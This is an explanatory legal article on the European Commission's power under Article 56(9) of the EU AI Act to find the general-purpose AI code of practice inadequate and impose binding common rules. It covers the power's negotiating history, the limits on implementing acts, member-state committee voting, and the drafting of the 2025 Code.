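# The European Commission's power to find the general-purpose AI code of practice inadequate and impose common rules

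## What the AI Act asks of model providers and what a code of practice is for

*Article 56*(9) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, impose binding common rules on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The Commission may do so if the voluntary code of practice meant to guide these companies was not ready by 2 August 2025, or if it judges the code inadequate. It found the present code adequate on 1 August 2025 and, as of December 2026, has not used the power. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, removed a related power to approve codes for the whole Union but left this one unchanged.

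### Which models and which companies

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. Chapter V concerns the models on which these systems are built. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model becomes a system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

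A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Large language models are the typical case. Because this definition leaves borderline cases unclear, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training compute) and if it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much compute. If the test and the definition give different results, the definition applies. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not covered by Chapter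 V of the Act, even if its training took ten times that much compute.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply whether the model is free or paid, whether it is offered online or as a download, and wherever the company is based. A developer in California or Hangzhou therefore comes under the Act as soon as it supplies a model commercially in the EU.

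Providers have extra duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This is the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, of a kind that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the products that contain them. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There is no agreed way to measure these capabilities directly, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines.

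A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence. The Commission will not accept that the provider's own safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

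The 10²⁵ threshold is outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a legal measure that amends or supplements parts of a law, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Any change would alter how many companies have the heavier duties, and so how many would be affected by common rules about those duties.

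### The duties

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, which must do four things:

- It must write technical documentation for the model, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- It must give companies that build the model into their own products the documentation they need to understand it.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
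- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply either kind of documentation if they meet certain conditions, but this exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave.
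- It must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The provider must assess and mitigate risk for as long as the model exists. The Commission interprets a model's life as beginning with the main training run, well before release.

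All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers.

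### Who decides

The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and does so through the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Every reference to the AI Office in the Act is a reference to the Commission, so the two are distinct in organisation but not in law. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate under Article 56, that is legally the Commission's judgement, and the Commission may then write the common rules.

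Member states can influence the Commission's decisions through two bodies. The first is the AI Board, which consists of representatives of all the member states. One state chairs it, and the AI Office is its secretariat. According to the European Commission, the Board gives advice, including on draft guidelines and draft implementing acts. The second is a committee of experts appointed by the member states, which votes on the Commission's drafts of binding rules. Under the examination procedure, it can reject a draft by qualified majority, which takes account of population as well as the number of states. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains how that vote works.

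### Guidelines, codes, standards and implementing acts

The Act gives each duty a few lines, and other documents supply the detail. They differ a good deal in legal force.

Guidelines have the least legal force. They set out how the Commission interprets the Act and intends to enforce it, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 10²³ test comes from guidelines, so the Commission can revise it by issuing new ones, whereas the 10²⁵ presumption is in the Act itself.

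A code of practice lists concrete measures by which a provider can carry out its duties under Articles 53 and 55. Signing one is voluntary. If the Commission has assessed a code as adequate, signatories can use it as a convenient way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission then focuses on checking whether they follow the code, and may treat adherence as a reason to lower a fine. The current code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), dates from 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission notes that the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

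A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Like a code, it is voluntary, but citation creates a presumption of conformity. This means the law treats a provider that follows the standard as compliant with the duties the standard covers, unless someone proves otherwise. A signatory of a code has no such protection. It has good evidence of compliance, which the Commission has said it will take seriously, but the Commission may still find that evidence insufficient. EU legislators relied on this difference in 2026, when they gave the "limited legal effect" of codes as a reason for removing the approval power.

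Under the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, which Marcelin and Apraxine expected to take a few years. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

An implementing act is binding. It is the measure by which the Commission sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law, subject to the committee vote. Common rules under Article 56(9) would take this form, and the European Commission states in its guidelines that they would apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models, with or without systemic risk. They would still be rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55. The Commission could use them to say what a proper model evaluation involves; it could not use them to add a ninth duty to the eight above. (The Act also provides for "common specifications",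 again by implementing act, but those would stand in for missing or unsatisfactory harmonised standards and not for a code.)

### The industry floor

The industry floor is the lowest level of safeguards a provider can have and still lawfully keep a model on the EU market. It can be far below what the average company does. Raising it requires nothing new of companies that already do more, but it makes those with the weakest safeguards improve them and limits how far others can lawfully cut their safety work to keep up with a rival.

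The eight duties leave open how much a provider must do to comply. For example, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct adversarial testing. One provider might decide that a week of tests by its own staff is enough, while another might conclude that it needs months of work by outsiders with access to a version of the model that lacks its usual safeguards. The article sets no minimum effort, does not mention outside evaluators, and names no test result at which a provider must withhold a model. Systemic risk, the category on which the duty depends, is no more precise. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law instead of resolving it, with systemic risk as a flexible and uncertain legal category.

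The Code narrows the choice, because its signatories accept, in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art" and that independent outside evaluators should assess their models. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory may do without outside evaluators in two cases: if its model is already proven comparably safe to another, or if it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The scope of the second exception depends on how hard a company must look. The Commission has signalled some patience on this by stating in its guidelines that, when it enforces the Act, it plans to take into account that the field of outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first.

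So the drafters of the Code could have left out outside evaluators, or removed the exceptions, without changing Article 55, and either choice would have changed the minimum standard. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects of frontier developers, and treated it as a minimum standard of practice. A voluntary document cannot strictly be a minimum for companies that have not signed it, but it comes close in practice because the Commission suggests that those companies compare their own measures with those in an adequate code.

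If the code determines how strict the requirements are in practice, it matters who writes it. Under Article 56 the Commission may invite all providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other experts may support the process. There are decent reasons to expect the result to be close to what companies already do. Providers know best what a measure costs and whether it works on their models, and a measure that some company already uses is the easiest to defend as feasible. Providers can also refuse to sign, and a code that the main ones reject is of little use to the Commission, so they have some influence over the draft even if they don't write it. Outside testing fits this pattern, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already using external evaluations in their risk assessments before releasing models in 2025, the year of the Code.

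This is only a tendency, and other participants push in the opposite direction. Independent experts chosen by the Commission drafted the Code. Marcelin and Apraxine report that on copyright, rights-holders wanted strict technical measures while providers wanted more discretion, and that the law was uncertain enough for the Code to have accommodated either approach.

A code's effect also depends heavily on whose existing practice it resembles. If drafters copy the most careful developers, those developers have nothing new to do, but a competitor that barely tests its models may have to change a great deal to comply. If drafters include only what every provider would sign without complaint, the code won't raise the minimum standard above the least careful provider's current practice.

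The Commission would need to get common rules past a committee of member states, but it would not need any provider to sign them. Providers could therefore no longer gain leverage by threatening not to sign the code. They would still have an advantage in knowledge, because officials writing an implementing act would depend on them to learn which safeguards work and what they cost.

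## 2023 to 2024: how the power to impose common rules was written

Codes of practice came into the AI Act late. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no duties for general-purpose AI models. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament had to agree on the law, and each added duties of its own, but neither proposed a code of practice. The Council's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note by the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, sets out how their positions differed. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose AI systems that the Commission would adjust by implementing acts. The Parliament wanted to write requirements for "foundation models", the usual name at the time for what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, directly into the law.

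### Self-regulation or binding duties

On 24 October 2023, negotiators seemed close to a deal on a tiered approach. The strictest duties would fall on the most capable models, and Parliament would give up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. Talks broke down on 10 November after some of the larger member states tried to withdraw the tiered approach, according to *EU AI Act update* (2023) by the law firm DLA Piper.

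Three of those states, Italy, France and Germany, put their objections in writing on 18 November. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. It opposed both "un-tested norms" for foundation models and two tiers of duties, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to do little more than publish a model card, a short document describing what a model can do, its limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. Sanctions could follow only after an observation period and an impact assessment, and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements without correcting the breaches.

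Parliament wanted the duties in the law. On 15 November, Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, said that leaving the matter to a future AI body and to implementing acts might end the deadlock, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario" (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). On 24 November, Parliament's negotiators circulated a paper on codes of practice. According to DLA Piper, the paper accepted codes only if they complemented binding transparency requirements for all foundation models and were drafted by small companies, civil society and academics.

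The three governments wanted codes to replace legal duties, while Parliament would accept codes only as an addition to them. On 19 November the Commission had offered a compromise that put the duties in the law and used codes to spell out how to meet them, at least for transparency, and this structure remained in the final law.

### How the fallback entered the text

The Spanish draft of 28 November gave codes more legal weight than they have today. The Commission could approve a code by implementing act, and a provider that followed an approved code would have a presumption of conformity. A provider that did not follow one would have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The draft made no provision for what would happen if nobody produced a usable code. The duties would still have applied, but each company would have had to work out for itself what they required.

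The member states approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, as Agence Europe noted in *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement*. A few days later the fallback was in the text. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from early December, let the Commission "intervene by means of implementing acts" if a code could not be finalised in time or the AI Office considered it inadequate. It also took the presumption of conformity away from codes and kept it for harmonised standards. The final wording differs again in ways that matter:

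| | Spanish draft, 28 November 2023 | Commission text, early December 2023 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of following a code | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission has approved the code | A way to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists | The same |
| Provider outside the code | Demonstrates alternative means to the Commission | Submits alternative means for the Commission's approval | Submits alternative means for the Commission's assessment |
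| No adequate code | No provision | Commission may intervene "to cover the obligations" | Commission may provide "common rules for the implementation of the obligations" |
| Member-state vote on the fallback | Not applicable | Not specified | Examination procedure |
| Deadline for a code | None | Nine months before the duties apply | 2 May 2025, three months before the duties apply |

Two of these changes narrowed the power. The wording "common rules for the implementation of the obligations" ties the Commission more closely to the duties already in Articles 53 and 55 than a power to intervene does, and the examination procedure gave member states' governments a say. The Council generally preferred that kind of control. The Council of the European Union note calls it important to keep implementing acts wherever legally sound, because they involve member states more closely than delegated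 acts, the main alternative.

The deadline changed in the other direction. Nine months would have given the Commission time to see that a code had failed and write its own rules before the duties began. Three months is very little time to draft technical rules and take them through a committee, so under the final text any common rules would probably arrive after the duties had started to apply.

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on models on 7 December, after a 22-hour session, and on the whole Act late on 8 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the result on models as close to the Commission's compromise, with codes that complement the rules rather than replace them. Its report on the final deal said Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. That judgment is fair for the duties, which are in the law and carry fines. The three governments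 got part of what they wanted, since providers help write the details and the first version of those details is voluntary.

The negotiations were private, so the purpose of the fallback has to be inferred from the text. Most obviously, it denies providers a veto, since without it they could have kept the duties vague by refusing to take part or to sign. It also gives them a reason to negotiate, because they have more say over a code than over an implementing act. It partly met Parliament's objection to self-regulation, but the Commission would still be free not to replace a failed code.

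### Article 56 as adopted

The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Its article on codes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces with the related recitals, has nine paragraphs. Seven of them concern how people draw up a code, use it and revise it:

- Paragraph 1 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes at EU level, taking international approaches into account.
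- Paragraph 2 requires the AI Office and the AI Board to "aim to ensure" that codes cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It lists four issues: how providers keep their documentation up to date, how detailed the summary of training content must be, what types of systemic risk exist and where they come from, and how providers assess and manage those risks. Risk management must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk.
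- Paragraph 3 lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to take part in the drafting, with others in a supporting role.
- Paragraph 4 asks for clear objectives, commitments or measures to reach them, and performance indicators where appropriate. The AI Office and the Board must also aim for codes that take account of everyone with an interest, including people whom the models affect.
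- Paragraph 5 concerns regular reports by participants to the AI Office on what they have done and with what results. Smaller companies may report less.
- Paragraph 7 lets the AI Office invite all providers to adhere to a code. Providers whose models pose no systemic risk may limit themselves to the part on Article 53.
- Paragraph 8 requires the AI Office to encourage revision of the codes where appropriate, especially as standards emerge.

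Most of these provisions require the AI Office and the Board only to "aim" for a code with certain features, so a code that lacks one of them does not automatically fail.

The Commission's powers are in paragraphs 6 and 9. Paragraph 6, in its 2024 version, required the AI Office and the Board to monitor how well codes achieve their objectives, assess whether they cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their assessment. It also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". Paragraph 9 sets the deadline of 2 May 2025 and, as a fallback, allows the Commission to provide common rules if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office considers the code inadequate after its assessment under paragraph 6. Whether the August date applies to both conditions or only to an unfinished code became a serious question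 after that date had passed.

Under paragraph 6 the Board assessed a code together with the AI Office, but under paragraph 9 the AI Office alone decides whether a code is inadequate. The 2024 text did not cover disagreement between the two. Its wording would have allowed the AI Office to find a code inadequate over the Board's objection. That would have been an odd first step, because the member states represented on the Board also appoint the committee that would vote on the common rules.

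Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 116 adds that codes should reflect the state of the art, help establish a taxonomy of systemic risks and focus on specific measures for assessing and mitigating them. Recital 117 calls codes a "central tool" for compliance and says the Commission may approve a code "or, alternatively" provide common rules. This fits the logic of Article 56, where common rules are meant for cases in which the code is missing or inadequate, so there would be no reason to approve it.

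### The four routes

For a provider, the 2024 text worked as a decision tree:

- Is there a finished code that the AI Office and the Board have assessed as adequate?
  - If yes, has the Commission also approved it by implementing act?
    - If yes, the code has general validity across the Union.
    - If no, has the provider signed the code?
      - If yes, the provider relies on the code to demonstrate compliance.
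      - If no, the provider must demonstrate alternative adequate means.
  - If no, has the Commission adopted common rules?
    - If yes, all providers follow the common rules.
    - If no, each provider must demonstrate alternative adequate means.

A harmonised standard would cut across the whole tree, because providers could then follow the standard and benefit from the presumption of conformity.

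Providers were normally meant to rely on an adequate code, but the Act uses "approved" inconsistently. Providers must show alternative means of compliance if they do not adhere to an "approved" code, yet Article 56 uses "approve" only for the implementing act that gives a code general validity. On a literal reading, a provider that signed a code the AI Office had merely assessed as adequate would still have had to show alternative means. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission rejected that reading and treated a favourable assessment as enough. The Commission's view is more sensible, because the assessment would otherwise have had almost no legal purpose.

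Under the Spanish draft, adherence to an adequate code gave a presumption of conformity. The adopted Act does not provide this, although *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from March 2025, says it does.

The Act never defined approval with "general validity". *The AI Act's GPAI Code* offers two readings. One compares it to German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to every employer in a sector. On this reading, approval would have made the code binding on companies that had refused to sign it, which would have prevented them from gaining an advantage over signatories. The other draws on the EU's data protection law, where general validity mainly extends a code's reach across member states. That would have changed little here, since the Commission alone supervises these models and its assessment already applies throughout the EU. On a middle reading, the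 code would have become the only way to demonstrate compliance.

Under any of these readings, the Commission could have extended a code but not rewritten it, so the content would still have come from a process in which providers had a large part. This is the main difference between general validity and common rules, and it is why the power to impose common rules did not become redundant when the Commission lost the power to grant general validity in July 2026.

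The Commission writes the common rules itself. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* takes the view that they would exist alongside the industry's code and guide all providers, including those that had signed it. It is unclear whether a provider could depart from common rules by showing that another method works just as well. Article 41 expressly allows this for common specifications, the implementing acts that can stand in for harmonised standards, if the provider justifies that its technical solution is at least equivalent. Article 56(9) has no such clause, which suggests that common rules would bind without exception, although the Commission could write some flexibility into them.

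Providers that choose not to sign the code may use alternative adequate means of compliance, as recital 117 confirms. This route also applies to all providers if there is neither an adequate code nor common rules. Negotiators changed "approval" to "assessment", so providers using this route do not need the Commission's permission before placing a model on the market. The Act sets no criteria for what counts as adequate, so the Commission has had to develop its expectations in guidelines and in practice.

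### What "adequate" means

The test in paragraph 6 is whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Assessors could read this formally and check that the code has some measure for each obligation, or read it substantively and ask whether a company that carried out those measures would fulfil its obligations.

The substantive reading is better because providers may use a code to demonstrate compliance, and following a code whose measures fall short of the law cannot demonstrate that. For example, a cybersecurity chapter whose only measure was a strong password policy would mention the duty without adequately covering it. Recital 116's reference to the state of the art also supports this reading.

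Even the substantive test only compares a code with the Act. Article 55 sets no minimum effort, so a code could be adequate while requiring much less than the most careful provider already does. The Commission couldn't find it inadequate merely because it would prefer something stricter. To impose common rules, it would have to explain which obligation the code fails to cover.

A code may look sufficient as written and still fail to reduce risk. Paragraph 6 treats this separately, as part of monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives. Paragraph 9 refers to the AI Office's "assessment under paragraph 6" without saying which part of that paragraph it means. The assessment could be read to include the monitoring, in which case poor results could support an inadequacy finding, or to mean only the published judgement on coverage. The first reading is more plausible where technology changes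 quickly, because Article 55 itself refers to the state of the art. A code that covered the duty to evaluate models in 2025 may no longer cover it once better evaluation methods exist, even if neither text has changed.

A finding of inadequacy does not oblige the Commission to do anything further. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* makes this point and treats the discretion as a source of influence, since providers cannot know in advance what the Commission will do. The Commission could ask the drafters to revise the code, request a harmonised standard, enforce Articles 53 and 55 case by case, or wait. Someone who wanted common rules would find it very hard to compel the Commission to adopt them through the courts, because an action for failure to act requires a duty to act, and the Act says only that the Commission "may" adopt such rules.

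### What would happen to signatories

The Act does not specify the consequences for a company that signed a code which the AI Office later finds inadequate. They have to be worked out from the Act's general scheme.

From then on, the signatory could no longer rely on its commitments under the code as a recognised way of meeting its duties, though they might still be good practice. Unless a harmonised standard existed, it would be in the same position as a provider that had never signed. It would follow common rules if the Commission adopted them, and otherwise demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. It would probably start by submitting what it already did under the code and adding whatever the AI Office had found missing.

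The company is fairly safe for its past conduct. Following a code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the company could in principle still have broken the law. But the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and it would struggle to call a company negligent for following measures the Commission itself had publicly assessed as adequate.

The company could also invoke legitimate expectations, a principle of EU law that protects people who rely on precise and unconditional assurances from an authority. This would help against a fine for past conduct. It would do little to stop the Commission from changing its assessment, because Article 56 provides for regular monitoring and revision, so a careful company would expect the rules to change. Paragraph 9 does not require a transition period, but the Commission would have good reason to include one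 in any common rules, if only because a company needs time to rebuild its testing programme.

A company that signs the code gets a period in which the Commission is unlikely to punish it for following the code, but it has no guarantee that the same level of safeguards will be enough later.

### What common rules could contain

Common rules would be an implementing act, and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) limits what such an act can contain. A law can let the Commission supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements" by delegated act under Article 290, or set uniform conditions for implementing the law under Article 291. Parliament and the Council keep control of the essential elements in both cases.

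An implementing act may neither amend nor supplement the law it implements, even in its non-essential elements. This is stricter than a ban on adding essential duties, which is how the limit is sometimes summarised. The Court of Justice stated the limit in 2014 in *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13), a case about a Commission decision on EURES, a network of European employment services. Parliament argued that the Commission had added to the underlying regulation. The Court held that, within this limit, the Commission may adopt measures that are necessary or appropriate for implementing a law and consistent with its essential general aims. It found that the decision only provided further detail, and dismissed the case.

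Almost any useful detail adds something, so much depends on where the Court draws the line between detail and supplement. It has interpreted detail broadly, as in *Fenix International* (C-695/20), decided in 2023, which concerned the company behind the subscription platform OnlyFans. The EU's directive on value added tax makes an intermediary liable for tax on a whole sale if it acts in its own name. An implementing regulation added a presumption that online platforms do so, and barred a platform from rebutting it if, for example, the platform sets the general terms of the sale. Fenix argued that this changed the directive. The Court disagreed and upheld the rule as a clarification of how the directive applies to platforms, even though the rule could decide whether a platform owed tax on everything its users paid or only on its own commission.

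The Court was stricter in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), decided in 2012. The Council had adopted rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency, under a power to add non-essential measures to the Schengen Borders Code. The rules covered when border guards could stop and search ships and where they could take the people on board. The Court annulled them because they required political choices that belonged to the legislature, and because they allowed serious interference with people's fundamental rights.

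Some cases under Article 56(9) are fairly easy. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a common rule that set a number of days would only add detail. A common rule could not require the Commission's permission before each release, because that would create a licensing system that the Act does not contain. Common rules also could not change the 10²⁵ threshold, because the Act provides for changing it by delegated act.

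The hard cases are rules that spell out a vague duty in demanding terms. Suppose the Commission required every provider of a model with systemic risk to use outside evaluators. A critic would say that this is a new duty because Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. The Commission could reply that it was specifying how to carry out the existing duty to evaluate models, much as the tax rule in *Fenix* specified when a platform acts in its own name. The Commission's argument seems stronger, particularly if it could show that internal testing alone no longer reflects the state of the art.

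A rule that fixed the level of risk at which a provider must withhold a model would be more open to legal challenge. Deciding how much risk society should accept in return for a useful technology looks like the kind of political choice that the Court reserved for the legislature in the Frontex case. But the legislature did address the matter in outline. Providers must mitigate systemic risks, and Article 56(2), to which Article 56(9) refers, expressly includes the measures for managing them. The Court has not decided a case close enough to settle this. A cautious Commission would probably prescribe how providers must set and justify their own limits rather than set the limits itself.

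An opponent might instead challenge Article 56(9) itself, arguing that such rules require a delegated act. That challenge would probably fail, because in *Commission v Parliament and Council* (C-427/12), a 2014 case about fees for approving biocides, the Court gave legislators wide discretion to choose between delegated and implementing acts.

Parliament has no vote on an implementing act. *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011*, which governs member-state control of these acts, lets either Parliament or the Council tell the Commission that a draft exceeds its powers. The Commission must then review the draft and give its decision, but it may keep the text unchanged. Parliament could then only ask the Court to annul the act after adoption, as it did in the EURES case. Providers could also challenge the rules, at the latest when contesting a fine based on them.

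### How the member states would vote

Article 98(2) of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 98 Committee procedure* (2024), applies the examination procedure in Article 5 of Regulation 182/2011 to common rules. Each member state sends representatives to the committee, and a Commission official chairs it but does not vote.

The chair submits the draft to the committee and, except in justified cases, must wait at least 14 days before holding a meeting. Members can propose amendments, and the chair can revise the draft until the committee gives its opinion. The chair must look for a solution with the widest possible support, so much of the bargaining happens before a vote. In justified cases, the chair can seek the committee's opinion in writing. A state that neither objects nor abstains by the deadline counts as agreeing, but any member can stop the written procedure and have the committee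 meet instead.

The committee decides by the qualified majority that the EU treaties set for the Council. This requires the support of at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so three states cannot block a decision whatever their population.

There are three possible outcomes. A vote against the draft can lead on to the appeal committee, which also consists of member-state representatives, usually more senior ones. So can a vote with no opinion, if one of the exceptions described below prevents adoption. The same three outcomes are then possible in the appeal committee:

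| Outcome | After the first committee | After the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | Commission must adopt the draft | Commission must adopt the draft |
| Qualified majority against | Commission may not adopt the draft; it can amend it or appeal | Commission may not adopt the draft |
| Neither, called "no opinion" | Commission may adopt the draft, with exceptions | Commission may adopt the draft |

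Under the exceptions in the bottom row, the Commission may not adopt the draft at once after a vote with no opinion if a simple majority of all member states opposes it, if the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion, or if the draft concerns one of several sensitive subjects, including "the protection of the health or safety of humans". It can then submit an amended draft to the same committee within two months or take the original to the appeal committee within one month. The AI Act does not forbid adoption without an opinion. It also does not provide for the urgent procedure in Regulation 182/2011, which lets the Commission adopt some acts before consulting the committee.

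If Germany, France and Italy repeated their opposition of 2023 in a vote on the common rules, and the other 24 states voted in favour, the draft would still pass. On Eurostat's population figures for 1 January 2025, Germany has about 18.6% of the EU's population, France 15.2% and Italy 13.1%, or about 47% together. The 24 states in favour would represent only about 53%, short of 65%, but three states cannot form a blocking minority. The committee would therefore give a positive opinion, and the Commission would have to adopt the rules.

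If Malta also joins the opposition, the positive majority disappears, because Malta is the fourth state opposed, even though it has little more than 0.1% of the population. Four states are also far too few for a majority against, so the committee delivers no opinion. The Commission may then adopt the rules anyway, unless an exception applies. Abstaining has the same effect as opposing here, because a positive opinion depends on the number of states in favour and the population they represent.

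Small states can delay the Commission in a different way. The simple-majority exception ignores population, so the 14 smallest member states could use it to block a draft's immediate adoption, although they have only about 12% of the EU's population. They would have to vote against the draft, since an abstention does not count as opposition. The exception does not apply in the appeal committee. If those 14 states opposed the draft again there and the other 13 supported it, the committee would still deliver no opinion, and the Commission could adopt the draft.

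### Whether the rule on health or safety applies

If common rules concern the protection of human health or safety, four states with enough combined population could prevent adoption after the first vote. It is reasonable to argue that they do, because the AI Act lists health and safety among the interests it protects and defines systemic risk to include harm to public health and safety. For example, a rule on how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is plainly meant to protect people from harm.

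The case against relies on the wording of Regulation 182/2011. Its list of acts that normally require the examination procedure includes both "security and safety" and the protection of health or safety. The exception for votes without an opinion includes only the second of these, which suggests that it does not automatically cover an act about safety in a broad sense. If the general aims of the AI Act were enough, every implementing act under it would qualify, even purely administrative ones.

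Past cases give some idea of what the exception usually covers. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the working of committees during 2013* records 23 drafts that went to the appeal committee, 21 of them about health and consumer protection. The subjects included genetically modified food and pesticides. These decisions were about particular products that people eat or are exposed to, which makes them fairly different from rules for testing AI models.

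Whether the exception applies probably depends on the content of each draft. Rules on copyright policies or technical documentation would not trigger it, but rules on mitigating biological or chemical risks might well. Paragraph 9 uses the plural "implementing acts", so the Commission could put the two kinds of rules in separate acts so that a dispute about one would not delay the other.

Either way, the exception delays adoption but does not give the four states a veto. The Commission can take the draft to the appeal committee, which must normally meet between 14 days and six weeks after the referral and give its opinion within two months. If that committee also gives no opinion, the Commission may adopt the rules, even on health or safety, so only a qualified majority against the draft can block it permanently.

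The Commission dislikes acting without a committee opinion. Its later proposal to reform the committee rules called votes that produced no opinion "particularly problematic" on sensitive subjects such as health and safety, where the Commission had been legally obliged to take authorisation decisions without a qualified majority of states for or against. Article 56(9) does not oblige it to act. If governments representing more than a third of the EU's population refused to support common rules, the Commission could adopt them and take the blame alone, or drop the draft.

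## September 2024 to July 2025: drafting the Code and the level of safeguards it set

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code. It looked for expertise and independence, including no financial interests. It divided the experts into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The three systemic risk groups, led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, together wrote the safety and security chapter.

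Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies, academics, rights-holders and civil society groups could comment in writing. The chairs also had workshops with model providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

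The experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024) and received 354 written responses. A second draft followed on 19 December (ActuIA, *Code of Good Practices for General-Purpose AI*) and drew 336 responses. The third came out on 11 March 2025. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May, but the Commission received the final version on 10 July (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025), almost ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

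### Common rules as a fallback

If the experts had needed another month, the Commission could have written common rules itself. There is no public evidence that anyone used this possibility as a threat during the talks.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions the May deadline but not what would follow if the experts missed it. Its preamble cites the paragraphs of Article 56 on reporting, monitoring and revision, but not paragraph 9. In March 2025 a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission would take no position on approving the Code until it saw the final draft, according to Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The same month, a group of the Act's negotiators sent a letter asking Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to reject the Code if necessary, but did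 not mention common rules in it.

Some technology companies argued that the missing Code was a reason to delay the Act, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Delays Release of AI Act's Code of Practice*. They evidently either did not expect the Commission to quickly impose its own rules or did not want it to.

No public evidence links any particular safeguard in the Code to the prospect of common rules, though providers could read about the Commission's power to impose them in Article 56, and officials may have raised it in private.

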